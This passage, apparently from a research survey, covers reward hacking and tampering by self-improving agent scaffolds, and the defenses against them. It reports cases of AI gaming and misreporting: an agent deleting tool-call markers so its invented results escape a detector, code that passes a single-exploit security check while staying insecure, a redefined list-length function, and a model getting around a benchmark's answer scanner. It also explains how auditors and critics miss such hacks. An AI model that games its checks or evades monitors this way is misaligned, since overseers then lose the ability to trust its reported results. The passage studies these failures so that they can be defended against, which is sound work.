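If variants selected on their score over a whole stream sacrificed more performance in early sessions to improve later ones than variants selected on a shorter score, then the longer score would have revealed the incentive to shape future inputs. The experiment would also need a control search with shuffled scores, because proposers may add notebooks to agents whatever the scores are.

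## Reward hacking by evolved scaffolds

A customer-support agent can resolve a larger share of its requests by sending people with complicated problems to a telephone line, without serving its customers any better. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure. A scaffold can also do this more directly if its code affects the scoring, for instance by writing the logs that a scoring program reads.

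When an agent hacks a single task, say by deleting a test it can't pass, the damage normally ends with that task. In a search over scaffolds, the hack can be in the scaffold's own code, and every descendant then inherits it. Selection also makes the hack more common. Suppose two agents each truly solve 40% of tasks, but a hack raises one agent's measured score to 60%. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, the agent with the hack is 2.7 times as likely as the other to become the next parent if both have the same number of working children.

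Removing a hack is harder than adding one. An edit that repairs the code brings the measured score back to 40%, so a loop that accepts only improvements rejects it. A loop with an archive keeps the repaired agent but chooses it less often as a parent. The hack can therefore remain in the scaffold that the developer deploys after the search.

A bad edit that doesn't raise the score can also spread alongside a real improvement. An agent can even save a hack without any search, as happened in the Factorio run.

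### Invented tool results in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of reward hacking when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in the model it ran on. When the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it wrote a full report of six passing tests without having run any. Preventing this would be a real improvement, so the researchers made it the goal of a separate search with 150 iterations.

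Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three enough because a scaffold that allows invented tool use on one task probably allows it on others. To detect invented tool use, they had the scaffold write marker tokens into its log whenever a tool actually ran. A marker in the model's own text meant the model was imitating a tool call. Each task earned up to one point for logs without invented tool use and, once it had that point, up to one more if the model used tools in all its calls. An agent's score was its average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

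An agent called node 114 reached the maximum score after two changes in its lineage. The second removed the code that wrote the markers and began recording tool calls in a different format, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The model still invented tool results, but the detector could no longer find them because it relied on the markers. The change looks like a routine switch to a tidier log format, and a reviewer who didn't know how the detector worked could easily have approved it.

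Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and made real progress. The first changes in its lineage improved the logging so that the scaffold could recognize invented tool use. Later changes were attempts to fix the problem, such as deleting the invented text when no tool had run. Deletion keeps false results out of the agent's later input, even if the model still produces them. A loop that returned its highest scorer would have returned node 114 instead of node 96.

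While the agents modified themselves, the researchers hid the functions that checked for invented tool use. The agents hacked more often when these functions were visible, though the researchers don't report how much more often. Hiding the functions helped but didn't prevent node 114's hack. The agent could still see the markers in its own code, and an instruction not to change them suggests that something depends on them. The more basic weakness was that the score relied on a record that the agent's own code produced. A separate program outside the agent's reach could have recorded the tool calls instead.

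### Perfect scores for insecure code

Reward hacking is possible even when the scoring program works as written. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) searched for scaffolds that help an agent write code that is both functional and secure. For each task, one set of tests checks whether the code works, and a known exploit checks whether an attacker could break it. With the starting scaffold, the agent's code passed both checks on 46.7% of the 30 search tasks.

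In one variant of the search, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new scaffold that did not lower the share of tasks with working code. This search reached 100% on functionality, security and the two combined. When Yu and colleagues read the winning scaffold's runs, they found that its code was not secure.

Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks that the proposer was optimizing. They don't identify the exact trick. The winner had not altered the grader, because all the protections for the scoring files were in place, and it had not fooled a model judge, because both checks ran the code. But code can pass a check that uses one known exploit by blocking only that attack, without removing the flaw, and a proposer that reads the raw results can learn what passes the check.

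They also repeatedly saw a milder form when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same tasks. Some of its agents assumed that every task contained the same kind of memory error. One treated every flaw as an out-of-bounds read in the code that decodes UTF-8 text. This worked often enough on the search tasks for the agent to survive. It is a borderline case of reward hacking because the fix does repair some programs, and a genuine improvement can also fail to carry over to new tasks.

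A user of AlphaEvolve has reported a simpler trick, in which an evolved program redefined the length of a list. Python lets a program replace the built-in function that counts a list's items. If a scorer calls that function in the same process as the program it is scoring, the program can make a list appear to have whatever length the scorer requires. AlphaEvolve searches over solutions rather than agents, but later programs made from the hacked one would likewise inherit the false count.

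### An audit of self-improving agents

People found these cases by reading the code or logs of suspicious winning scaffolds. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched for such edits systematically by having a language model examine every change in the public records of several systems.

They classify each suspect edit by where it acts and by what rule it breaks. The first part of the label is one of five roles that code can play in the search:

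- *execution*, which loads and runs a variant
- *evaluation*, which turns the variant's output into a score or judgment
- *selection*, which decides which variants to keep
- *recording*, which stores versions, results and decisions
- *propagation*, which supplies variants, records or memory to later rounds

The second part is one of seven obligations:

| Obligation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
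| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the procedure that governs it |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within the permitted boundary |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
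| Provenance | Every result belongs to the variant, run and source it names |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing when a judgment is made |

In one example, a large and mostly harmless change contains two lines that replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it, so the recorded accuracy no longer reflects the measured result.

Wang and colleagues label an edit only by what the code did before and after it, deliberately leaving out what the model intended and whether the edit helped the variant. An edit that drops some entries from a log could count as tampering even if no score depends on the log, so the audit's count includes more than reward hacking.

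#### Testing the auditors

Real changes don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues made a test set by planting edits. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair sit at the same place and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation, so an auditor can't succeed by flagging everything that touches a score.

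In the harder of the two tasks, models had to find the planted edits without being told where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly flagged almost no harmless edits but found only 24.8% of the tampering. A small model that the researchers trained for the task found 83.4% but also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so it barely distinguished between the two.

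Auditors were worse at explaining the tampering than at finding it. Luna found the edit and labeled its role correctly for 40.2% of the planted edits, and its obligation correctly for 46.0%. So Luna's breakdowns of tampering by type are less reliable than its counts.

#### What the audit found in real runs

Wang and colleagues used Luna for the real runs because it was cheap. The last column of the table shows the average number of findings that the best agent at the end of each run had inherited or introduced itself.

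| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | lineage not recorded |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents change the files they work on rather than their own scaffolds. Wang and colleagues included it for comparison.

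In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose runs lasted 80 to 100 iterations, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agents. Some of AFlow's final agents had no findings, but its runs lasted at most 20 iterations, so findings had less time to build up.

#### How much tampering the figures show

The test measured error rates on single planted edits, whereas the headline figures count whole iterations. An iteration can contain many edits, and one false alarm is enough to flag it. If an iteration contains ten harmless edits and Luna has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each, it flags the iteration 48% of the time. With fifteen harmless edits, the figure is 62%, about the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The seeded test therefore can't rule out that false alarms make up much of the total.

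However, the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering and may have missed real cases too. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its findings on real changes by hand. But real tampering may look different from the planted kind, and Luna may more easily recognize edits written by a model from its own family. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

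Luna gave 59% of its findings in Hyperagents the role label "evaluation", although hyperagents could not edit the benchmark's scoring. Many of these findings presumably concern evaluation code that the hyperagents wrote for their own use, such as the code that compared results across generations. A fault in that code could misdirect later edits without making the benchmark score wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, but the audit flagged most of its iterations. Careless changes to logs may explain the difference, because they would count as tampering without being malicious. The largest group of findings in that system, 30%, concerned recording.

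The 5.2 and 3.5 findings in the final agents also don't show that selection favored tampering. If each change in a hyperagent's lineage added 0.94 findings and nothing removed them, a lineage of six changes would accumulate about 5.6 through inheritance alone. In the Price equation, this increase would fall under the editing term. To find out whether tampering helped agents win, researchers could compare the rate of findings in winners' lineages with the rate elsewhere in the archive. They could also undo each flagged edit in a final agent and rerun the benchmark.

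The audit gives good reason to inspect evolved scaffolds before relying on them, since questionable edits seem common and can survive for a whole run. But it doesn't measure how much of any system's reported improvement is false.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The most basic defense is to prevent the agent and the proposer from changing the files that produce the score. Yu and colleagues tested what happens without this defense by turning off the isolated containers in which evaluations normally run and the program that restores protected files. The agent edited the grading script, and its reported score was 100% on every measure.

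The normal setup makes this impossible. Before each edit to the scaffold, the system saves a copy of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests. It restores them after the edit, which undoes any changes to them before the new scaffold runs. The evaluation container has no network access and never contains the reference solutions or held-out tasks. The proposer may rewrite everything else, including the scaffold's most basic code.

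An instruction to leave the scoring files alone is much weaker, as node 114 showed with the markers. Meta-Harness tells its proposer which files it may not change, but according to Yu and colleagues, its code doesn't enforce this. They don't report the proposer ever breaking the rule.

A scaffold's own tests need a different kind of protection, because the search may rewrite them along with the rest of the code, and the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it. Harmony Harness therefore checks that every named test condition in the parent still exists in the child. If a new scaffold fails this check or another basic one, the proposer gets one chance to repair it before the system rejects it. The check prevents deletion, but the search can still make a condition easier to satisfy while keeping its name.

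None of these safeguards would have prevented the perfect score for insecure code, which occurred with all the file protections switched on. Protecting the scorer ensures that the loop uses the scoring program as written, but it doesn't make that program measure what the designers want.

### Hiding answers and scoring details

The logs that help a proposer write better edits can also reveal what the scorer checks, so hiding them makes hacking harder but can slow real improvement.

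*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the proposer and the agent different information. The benchmark tests how well language models can improve a scaffold around a fixed model. The proposer has 160 validation tasks and may read their expected answers, the scores and the full logs, but it can write only to the scaffold and a scratch folder. On each run, the agent receives a read-only copy of the scaffold, a fresh workspace, and a version of the task without answers or scoring fields. The scoring programs stay on the host machine, outside both sandboxes.

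A proposer could still copy validation answers into the scaffold's prompts. This might raise the validation score, but the final result comes from 448 other tasks. The system runs these only after freezing the scaffold, and the proposer gets no feedback from them.

Held-out tasks are a good defense against memorized answers and fixes that suit only the search tasks, but they don't help when a hack works on every task. Node 114 would probably have scored perfectly on new tasks too, because the detector would have found no markers there either. Catching such a hack requires a different measurement, such as having a person read the logs.

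#### Answers on the web

Some tasks in Evo-Bench require web searches, which may lead the agent to the benchmark's answers. Switching off web access would make these tasks impossible, so Huang and colleagues scan everything that web and shell tools return to the agent for patterns typical of benchmark datasets and answer keys. If they confirm a match, the attempt scores zero. They don't penalize searches that fail to find the answers.

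A model can evade such a scan by rewording or encoding what it found, so Huang and colleagues also had a Codex-based auditor examine the full proposer and agent logs from every run. Of the nine models they tested as proposers, only MiniMax M3 tried to get around the scanner. They scored the affected attempts as zero, and MiniMax M3 finished fifth with a corrected score of 41.4, compared with 29.7 for the starting scaffold.

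The pattern scan alone would have missed the evasion, so the case shows the value of adding a second check that works differently. The evidence is weaker for the other eight models, because Huang and colleagues report no test of how often the auditor misses such behavior. They also ran no comparison without the controls, so their results don't show how much hacking the controls prevented.

### Critics that review each change

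*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a predictable risk of searching over scaffolds. A language model that proposes edits can write structured exploits that small numerical changes to weights could not express. It might put benchmark answers into a prompt, or add a component that rewrites the agent's output into whatever form the scorer accepts. To guard against this, a loop can have a model review each edit before accepting it.

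Every proposed edit in HarnessX comes with a statement of which parts it changes, what it should achieve, and which tasks should improve or get worse. A model called the Critic compares this statement with the logs and can trigger one revision. A fixed program then makes the final decision by checking whether the statement is complete, the code runs, and the scaffold still solves the tasks it solved before.

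A partly hacked edit passed all these checks on GAIA's web-browsing questions. In round 10, an edit that combined a tool, a prompt and some settings raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%, a net gain of five questions out of 103. Logs examined in the next round showed that the tool had improved retrieval for most of the newly solved questions, but that for some the agent had exploited regularities in the format the scorer accepted instead of retrieving the answer. In round 12, another edit restricted the tool to questions where a second retrieval method could confirm its output.

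The Darwin Agent Team counts this as a success because the system detected and limited the hack within two rounds. It is also evidence that the Critic let the hack through, and that reading the logs after the edit had run worked better than judging the edit in advance. The reported score for this combination of model and benchmark, 83.5%, is the highest of the run. It comes from round 11, when the hacked tool was in use but not yet restricted, so some of the questions counted as solved may not have been solved honestly.

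The rule against losing solved tasks could even preserve a hack. Once the scorer accepts a hacked answer, the task counts as solved, so an edit that removes the hack appears to make the scaffold worse. A developer who uses such a rule needs a way to remove successes from the record if they later turn out to be false.

A critic can also identify a risk and approve the edit anyway. In another HarnessX run, on a customer-service benchmark, the Critic noted that five edits in a row were of the same kind but still approved a sixth. Compliance with the benchmark's rules then fell from 94.7% to 80.7%. The cause was an accidental conflict between instructions rather than reward hacking, but the case shows that a warning does little good if the loop can proceed regardless.

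Yu and colleagues use a reviewer to estimate the risk that an edit fits only the search tasks. They show it the edit and the proposer's diagnosis but withhold the logs of the failures that the edit should fix, because they worry that almost any edit looks reasonable to a model that has just read about the failure it addresses. To test the reviewer, they designed 11 kinds of bad edit to plant in real scaffolds, from code that recognizes particular tasks by name to code that blocks whatever the known exploit can reach. They also designed harmless edits that look suspicious, since a reviewer that rejected those would block useful changes. They don't report how many of the bad edits the reviewer caught.

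Experience with HarnessX suggests that reviewers should see what happened when the agent ran, but Yu and colleagues worry that evidence of failures will make reviewers too lenient. Both concerns can be addressed if one reviewer judges the edit without the logs before the edited agent runs, and another checks afterward how the agent achieved its new successes.

#### The cost and limits of auditing every change

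Auditing a change costs far less than testing it. In the seeded test, auditing samples for tampering cost about $8 for 1,801 samples with Luna, or less than half a cent each, and about 14 cents each with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. A developer could have several models audit every change without noticeably raising the cost of a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

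The larger difficulty is that a search gives hacks many chances to get past the auditor. Suppose a proposer includes one hack in each of ten rounds, and the auditor has a 74.9% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. At least one hack gets through 94% of the time, and 76% of the time even at Sol's detection rate of 86.7%. The loop rejects the hacks that the auditor catches, so selection favors the ones the auditor misses. A proposer that can read the auditor's reasons for rejecting an edit may also learn to write hacks that look harmless.

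It makes sense to audit the final winner as well as each change, preferably with a stronger model that played no part in the search. An inherited hack is still in the winner's code, and the archive of a system such as the Darwin Gödel Machine shows which edit introduced it. The developer can then remove that edit, retest the scaffold, and check the other descendants of the agent in which the hack first appeared.

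## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A search can raise a scaffold's score without any tampering and still produce an agent that is no better at new tasks. There are four possible explanations for a higher score, and several can apply at once:

| Explanation | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | The agent has improved at this kind of task | The gain survives all the controls below |
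| More attempts | The search or the new scaffold spent more runs on each task | Give the starting scaffold the same number of runs and the same feedback |
| Memorized tasks | The scaffold contains facts or fixes that suit only the search tasks | Test on held-out tasks |
| Lucky noise | The winner happened to do well when the loop scored it | Rerun the winner and the starting scaffold several times after selection |

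Extra attempts alone can greatly raise the measured success rate. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. A search that tries five variants on the task and counts any success would show this rise even if the variants were identical. The scaffold can also include extra attempts, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents began to write several solutions and choose among them.

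Each control leaves the other problems in place. A scaffold that makes five attempts will also do better on held-out tasks. Memorized answers will still work when the developer reruns the search tasks. Reruns mainly correct for luck, which accounted for most of the winner's lead in the earlier example of ten noisy variants.

### Terminal-Bench with equal budgets

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold search with simpler ways to spend the same number of runs. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Every method started from a scaffold with a single command-line tool and had five runs per task:

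- Parallel sampling runs the starting scaffold five times and picks one result.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the scaffold fixed, but gives each attempt a summary of the previous one.
- Scaffold evolution revises one scaffold for the whole benchmark over five rounds. Wang and colleagues used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a search method by Lin and colleagues, without the component that looks up existing scaffolds for the benchmark.
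- Per-task adaptation revises the scaffold separately for each task.

In one condition, the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other, the tests provided feedback and identified successful attempts. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved by at least one of five attempts.

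| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task adaptation | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the evolved scaffold scored slightly below the starting one, and with GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The model's judgments of its own work were apparently too unreliable to guide the revisions.

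With tests, the pass@1 figures for evolution (69.7%) and parallel sampling (82.0%) are not directly comparable, because parallel sampling gets credit for a task if any of its five attempts passes the tests. The pass@5 column is a fairer comparison. Evolution solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once, while five attempts with the unchanged scaffold solved 82.0%. Retrying was therefore at least as good as revising the scaffold.

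Comparing methods at equal budgets can also undervalue a reusable scaffold. The search is run only once, whereas parallel sampling needs five runs on every new task and a way to recognize the right answer among them. Evolution could still be worthwhile if its scaffold worked on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose the best scaffold on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. The change was +1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, zero with GPT-5.4 and −1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini. When they doubled the budget with Claude Opus 4.6, the score went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

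This test is small and could have missed a real gain of a few points. Two runs of 34 tasks with three models make 204 attempts, so each average has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The test also covers only one search method, with part of it switched off, and at most ten rounds. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a gain on the search tasks will carry over to new ones.

The edits were mostly sensible. Many, especially in per-task adaptation, recorded facts about a particular task. For a task that involved counting a dataset's tokens, the proposer added the dataset's settings and column names to the prompt. For another, it specified which version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues observe that a competent agent could usually rediscover such facts within one run. Storing them saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, but a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

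### Why games gave a different result

A better scaffold may not improve results on Terminal-Bench much, because current models solve most of its tasks with a shell and a short prompt, and the remaining failures may reflect limits of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore turned to long games, in which the agent has more room to improve, must work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays.

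For the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, they started from VISTA, a scaffold built for these games, with its memory turned off. Every version had 2,000 actions per game. One kept the scaffold fixed, while the others let the agent edit parts of it during play. These are the average scores out of 100:

| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
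| Memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic triggers | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full editing raised the scores by about 80% relative to the fixed scaffold. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person to finish a level gets a quarter of the credit. The number of levels completed rose by less, from 4.5 to 6.2 per game with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 3.5 to 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

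Most of the editing was writing and using tools. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, for instance to compare two frames of the game. A tool is useful in a long game because the agent can reuse it under the same rules. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed scaffold and 100 with full editing.

The gains were smaller on five EdgeBench games, where the agent had 12 hours per game and started with Claude Code or Codex. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, a relative gain of about 11% across the two models. In three of the ten comparisons, the edited scaffold did slightly worse.

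These experiments control for extra attempts but don't test transfer, because the agent adapted its scaffold to each game and was then scored on that same game. The ARC-AGI-3 result is also weak evidence for selection by score, because the agent edited its scaffold as it played, much like Prime Agent, and no outer loop compared complete variants.

### Evidence of transfer

Darwin Gödel Machine tested whether the gains transfer. It ran its best agents with models not used in the search, and it also tested agents evolved on SWE-bench on Polyglot, and vice versa. The evolved agents still beat the starting agent. Their success on a different benchmark is good evidence that memorization doesn't fully explain the gains, because the tasks were new.

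The gains probably carried over because the starting agent's file editor was so crude that a better one would help almost any model with almost any programming task. The tests therefore don't show that a search can improve an already good scaffold. Some of the starting agent's descendants also had extra attempts built in, while the starting agent was tested without them.

AHE raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, a gain of six or seven tasks out of 89. But Wang and colleagues point out that AHE was among the methods that searched and reported results on the same benchmark, so this gain could include memorized fixes and luck.

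#### Self-Harness

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model that runs the agent also proposes changes to the agent's scaffold. The loop groups failed runs by what went wrong, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The loop then tests the edits separately and merges those it accepts.

The experiments covered three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld. All nine combinations improved on both the "held-in" tasks, whose logs the proposer used, and the "held-out" tasks, whose logs it never saw. These are the success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

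| Model | Held-in, before | Held-in, after | "Held-out", before | "Held-out", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 | 36.0 | 23.8 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5 | 47.7 | 57.0 | 42.9 | 57.1 |

However, the loop used the "held-out" tasks to decide which edits to accept. An edit had to do at least as well as the current scaffold on both sets of tasks and better on at least one. The held-out tasks therefore served as validation data, and scores on them are not an independent test. Hiding the logs made it hard for the proposer to copy answers from those tasks, but the loop could still select edits that scored well on them by chance.

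The set was also small. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with 21 tasks and two attempts at each, which would give a score near 50% a standard error of almost eight points. MiniMax M2.5 gained 21 points on these tasks but only seven on the tasks whose failures it had analyzed. Memorization would have produced a larger gain on the analyzed tasks, so the difference is more likely due to luck in a small set.

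Some of the improvement is probably real. For example, the edits included an instruction for MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early, and on one task the agent then wrote its answer before time ran out, which it had failed to do before. A final run on tasks that were not used to propose or accept edits would give a better estimate of the total gain.

#### How often useless edits pass

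*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) measured how easily edits with little real effect pass such rules. In 27 searches on AppWorld, each proposed edit deleted one instruction that barely affected task success. The loop ran the old and new scaffolds once each on 40 tasks.

A rule that accepted any increase in score let through 48% of these edits. A single-run version of the Self-Harness rule, which required no loss on either half of the tasks and a gain on at least one, let through 44%. A paired significance test, like the one in MemCodex, let through 4%. The gains selected by the first rule didn't carry over to fresh tasks, where its final scaffolds solved 35.8%, compared with 40.0% for the starting scaffold.

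The significance test is so strict that it can also reject useful edits. When an edit truly raised success by 7.5 points, the test accepted it in only 8% of decisions, while the higher-score rule accepted it in 96%. Loosening the test's threshold from 5% to 20% raised its acceptance rate for this edit to 54%. With only 40 tasks, a loop can't reliably accept small improvements while rejecting useless edits.

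### More reliable or more capable

Even a gain that remains after every control can mean either that the agent solves the same tasks more reliably or that it solves tasks it couldn't solve before. Kim and colleagues call the first *elicitation* and the second *expansion*. Suppose an agent solves two of four tasks half the time and never solves the other two, for an average of 25%. A new scaffold that solves the first two every time and one that solves all four half the time would both raise the average to 50%, but only the second would be expansion.

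They distinguish the two by repeating every task many times and estimating pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a scaffold mainly makes existing successes more frequent, its advantage shrinks as k grows, because the old scaffold eventually solves the same tasks.

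This happened on LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. Search with Meta-Harness raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points, but its pass@64 by only 3 points. Of the 25.1 points, 21.0 came from tasks that the old scaffold had already solved at least once. With the new scaffold, GPT-OSS-20B also beat GPT-OSS-120B with the old scaffold by 16 points on a single attempt, but the larger model led when each had 11 or more attempts.

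The new scaffold let the model answer some questions it otherwise couldn't, when it changed what information the model could get. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold repeated the original question in its second search and never found the relevant page in 128 runs. The new one searched for the name it had just found, reached the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. Even many more retries with the old scaffold would probably not have found the answer.

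Kim and colleagues also found that the gains were weaker on hard tasks. With the old scaffold, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts. With two optimized scaffolds, it solved 70.7% and 73.2%. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the old scaffold. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, so the larger model's lead would be only two or three questions. Still, all 40 scaffolds from one search scored below the larger model at every number of attempts. A new search that emphasized hard questions raised single-attempt success from 56.9% to 59.3% but didn't increase the number solved in 128 attempts.

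The scaffold from the text-classification search also transferred poorly. On three new datasets, the share of examples it solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the original scaffold's. One cause was a rule that chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. For Banking77, a dataset of customer questions, the rule chose a prompt that allowed several labels per answer. That prompt suited LawBench cases with several charges, but Banking77 accepts exactly one label, so the model could include the right label and still fail.

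Elicitation is still useful. A user who needs one answer benefits when an agent succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50%, especially if nobody can check which of many attempts is correct. Expansion matters more to whether an agent could keep improving itself by building on successes that were previously out of reach.

### Limiting what the search can keep

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, try to make the gains transfer by restricting how the search responds to its scores. RRSI stands for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. The search may edit any part of the scaffold, but it follows several rules:

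- Each candidate can contain only a few separate edits. The limit falls from three or four in the first round to one by the end, so that it becomes easier to tell which edit caused a change in the score.
- The proposer receives a record of earlier edits and their results. If progress stalls, the loop reserves a proposal for a part of the scaffold that the search hasn't yet tried to change.
- Before testing, a model rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
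- The loop measures how much the unchanged scaffold's score varies between evaluations. It rejects any candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than this amount.
- A candidate that uses more tokens must also score higher. Components that have produced no gain for four or five rounds become targets for deletion.

These rules are less strict than a significance test. A candidate whose gain is within the noise can still pass if it saves tokens or adds a new kind of component. The limit on token use is also loose. In the coding runs, a candidate that gained two percentage points could use almost twice as many tokens.

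The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.8 on office and legal work. All methods searched with the same number of candidates, using 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark. Xia and colleagues then tested the final scaffolds on 40 new Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents).

| Method | Search tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Average on other benchmarks |
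|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE (Test-Time Harness Evolution) | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Same search without RRSI's rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved on new tasks from the same benchmark, unlike in Wang and colleagues' test. On the other benchmarks, AHE and TTHE scored below the starting scaffold, and only RRSI gained more than one point. RRSI also had the smallest gain on the search tasks, as one would expect if its rules prevented some overfitting. Removing its proposal rules lowered its average on the other benchmarks to 41.9, and removing its acceptance rules lowered it to 41.0.

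RRSI's largest gain on search tasks was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same scaffold gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used. The largest gain on any other benchmark was 4.7 points, on JobBench with Claude Opus 4.8. Most of a large gain on the search tasks can therefore fail to carry over to other tasks, even with these rules.

The individual gains are uncertain. For example, Xia and colleagues report a rise from 34.2% to 37.9% on the 480 APEX-Agents tasks, but each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The results are stronger evidence when taken together, because scores rose on all six sets of tasks that the searches didn't use. Engineering simulators score one of these sets, so the gains don't all depend on how a model rates writing.

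More computation may explain part of the improvement. RRSI's scaffold used 2.42 million tokens per Harvey LAB run, compared with 1.56 million for the starting scaffold. This doesn't affect the comparison with other search methods in the same way, because they all used more tokens than RRSI. Letting the starting scaffold use 55% more tokens on each task would show how much of the gain came from better design.

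### A lower bound on improvement

An edit that fixes failures can also break tasks the agent used to solve. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition under which the fixes must outweigh the losses:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

J is the agent's average reward over the tasks that users bring, and Z is the old agent's failure rate. L is the amount that improvement on failed tasks adds to the overall average. If the old agent fails 30% of the time and the new version gains an average of 16.7 points on those failures, L is 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.05. δ caps the average size of the change, up or down, in expected reward on tasks the old agent solved. A task that the old agent solves only some of the time counts partly as a failure and partly as a success.

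The total change is L plus (1 − Z) times the average change on previously solved tasks, and that average can't be lower than −δ. With L = 0.05 and Z = 0.3, a limit of δ = 0.04 guarantees a gain of at least 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. With δ = 0.08, the lower bound is −0.006, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. The new agent may still be better, because δ covers improvements on previously solved tasks as well as losses.

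The theory assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the distribution of user tasks doesn't depend on the agent. The second assumption fails when an agent affects which tasks it gets, as in the example of the support agent that sent difficult customers to a telephone line. Cai and colleagues give a correction for this case, but to use it the developer has to know a limit on how much the tasks will change before deploying the agent. The guarantee also applies only to the reward, so it doesn't distinguish a real improvement from a higher score due to reward hacking.

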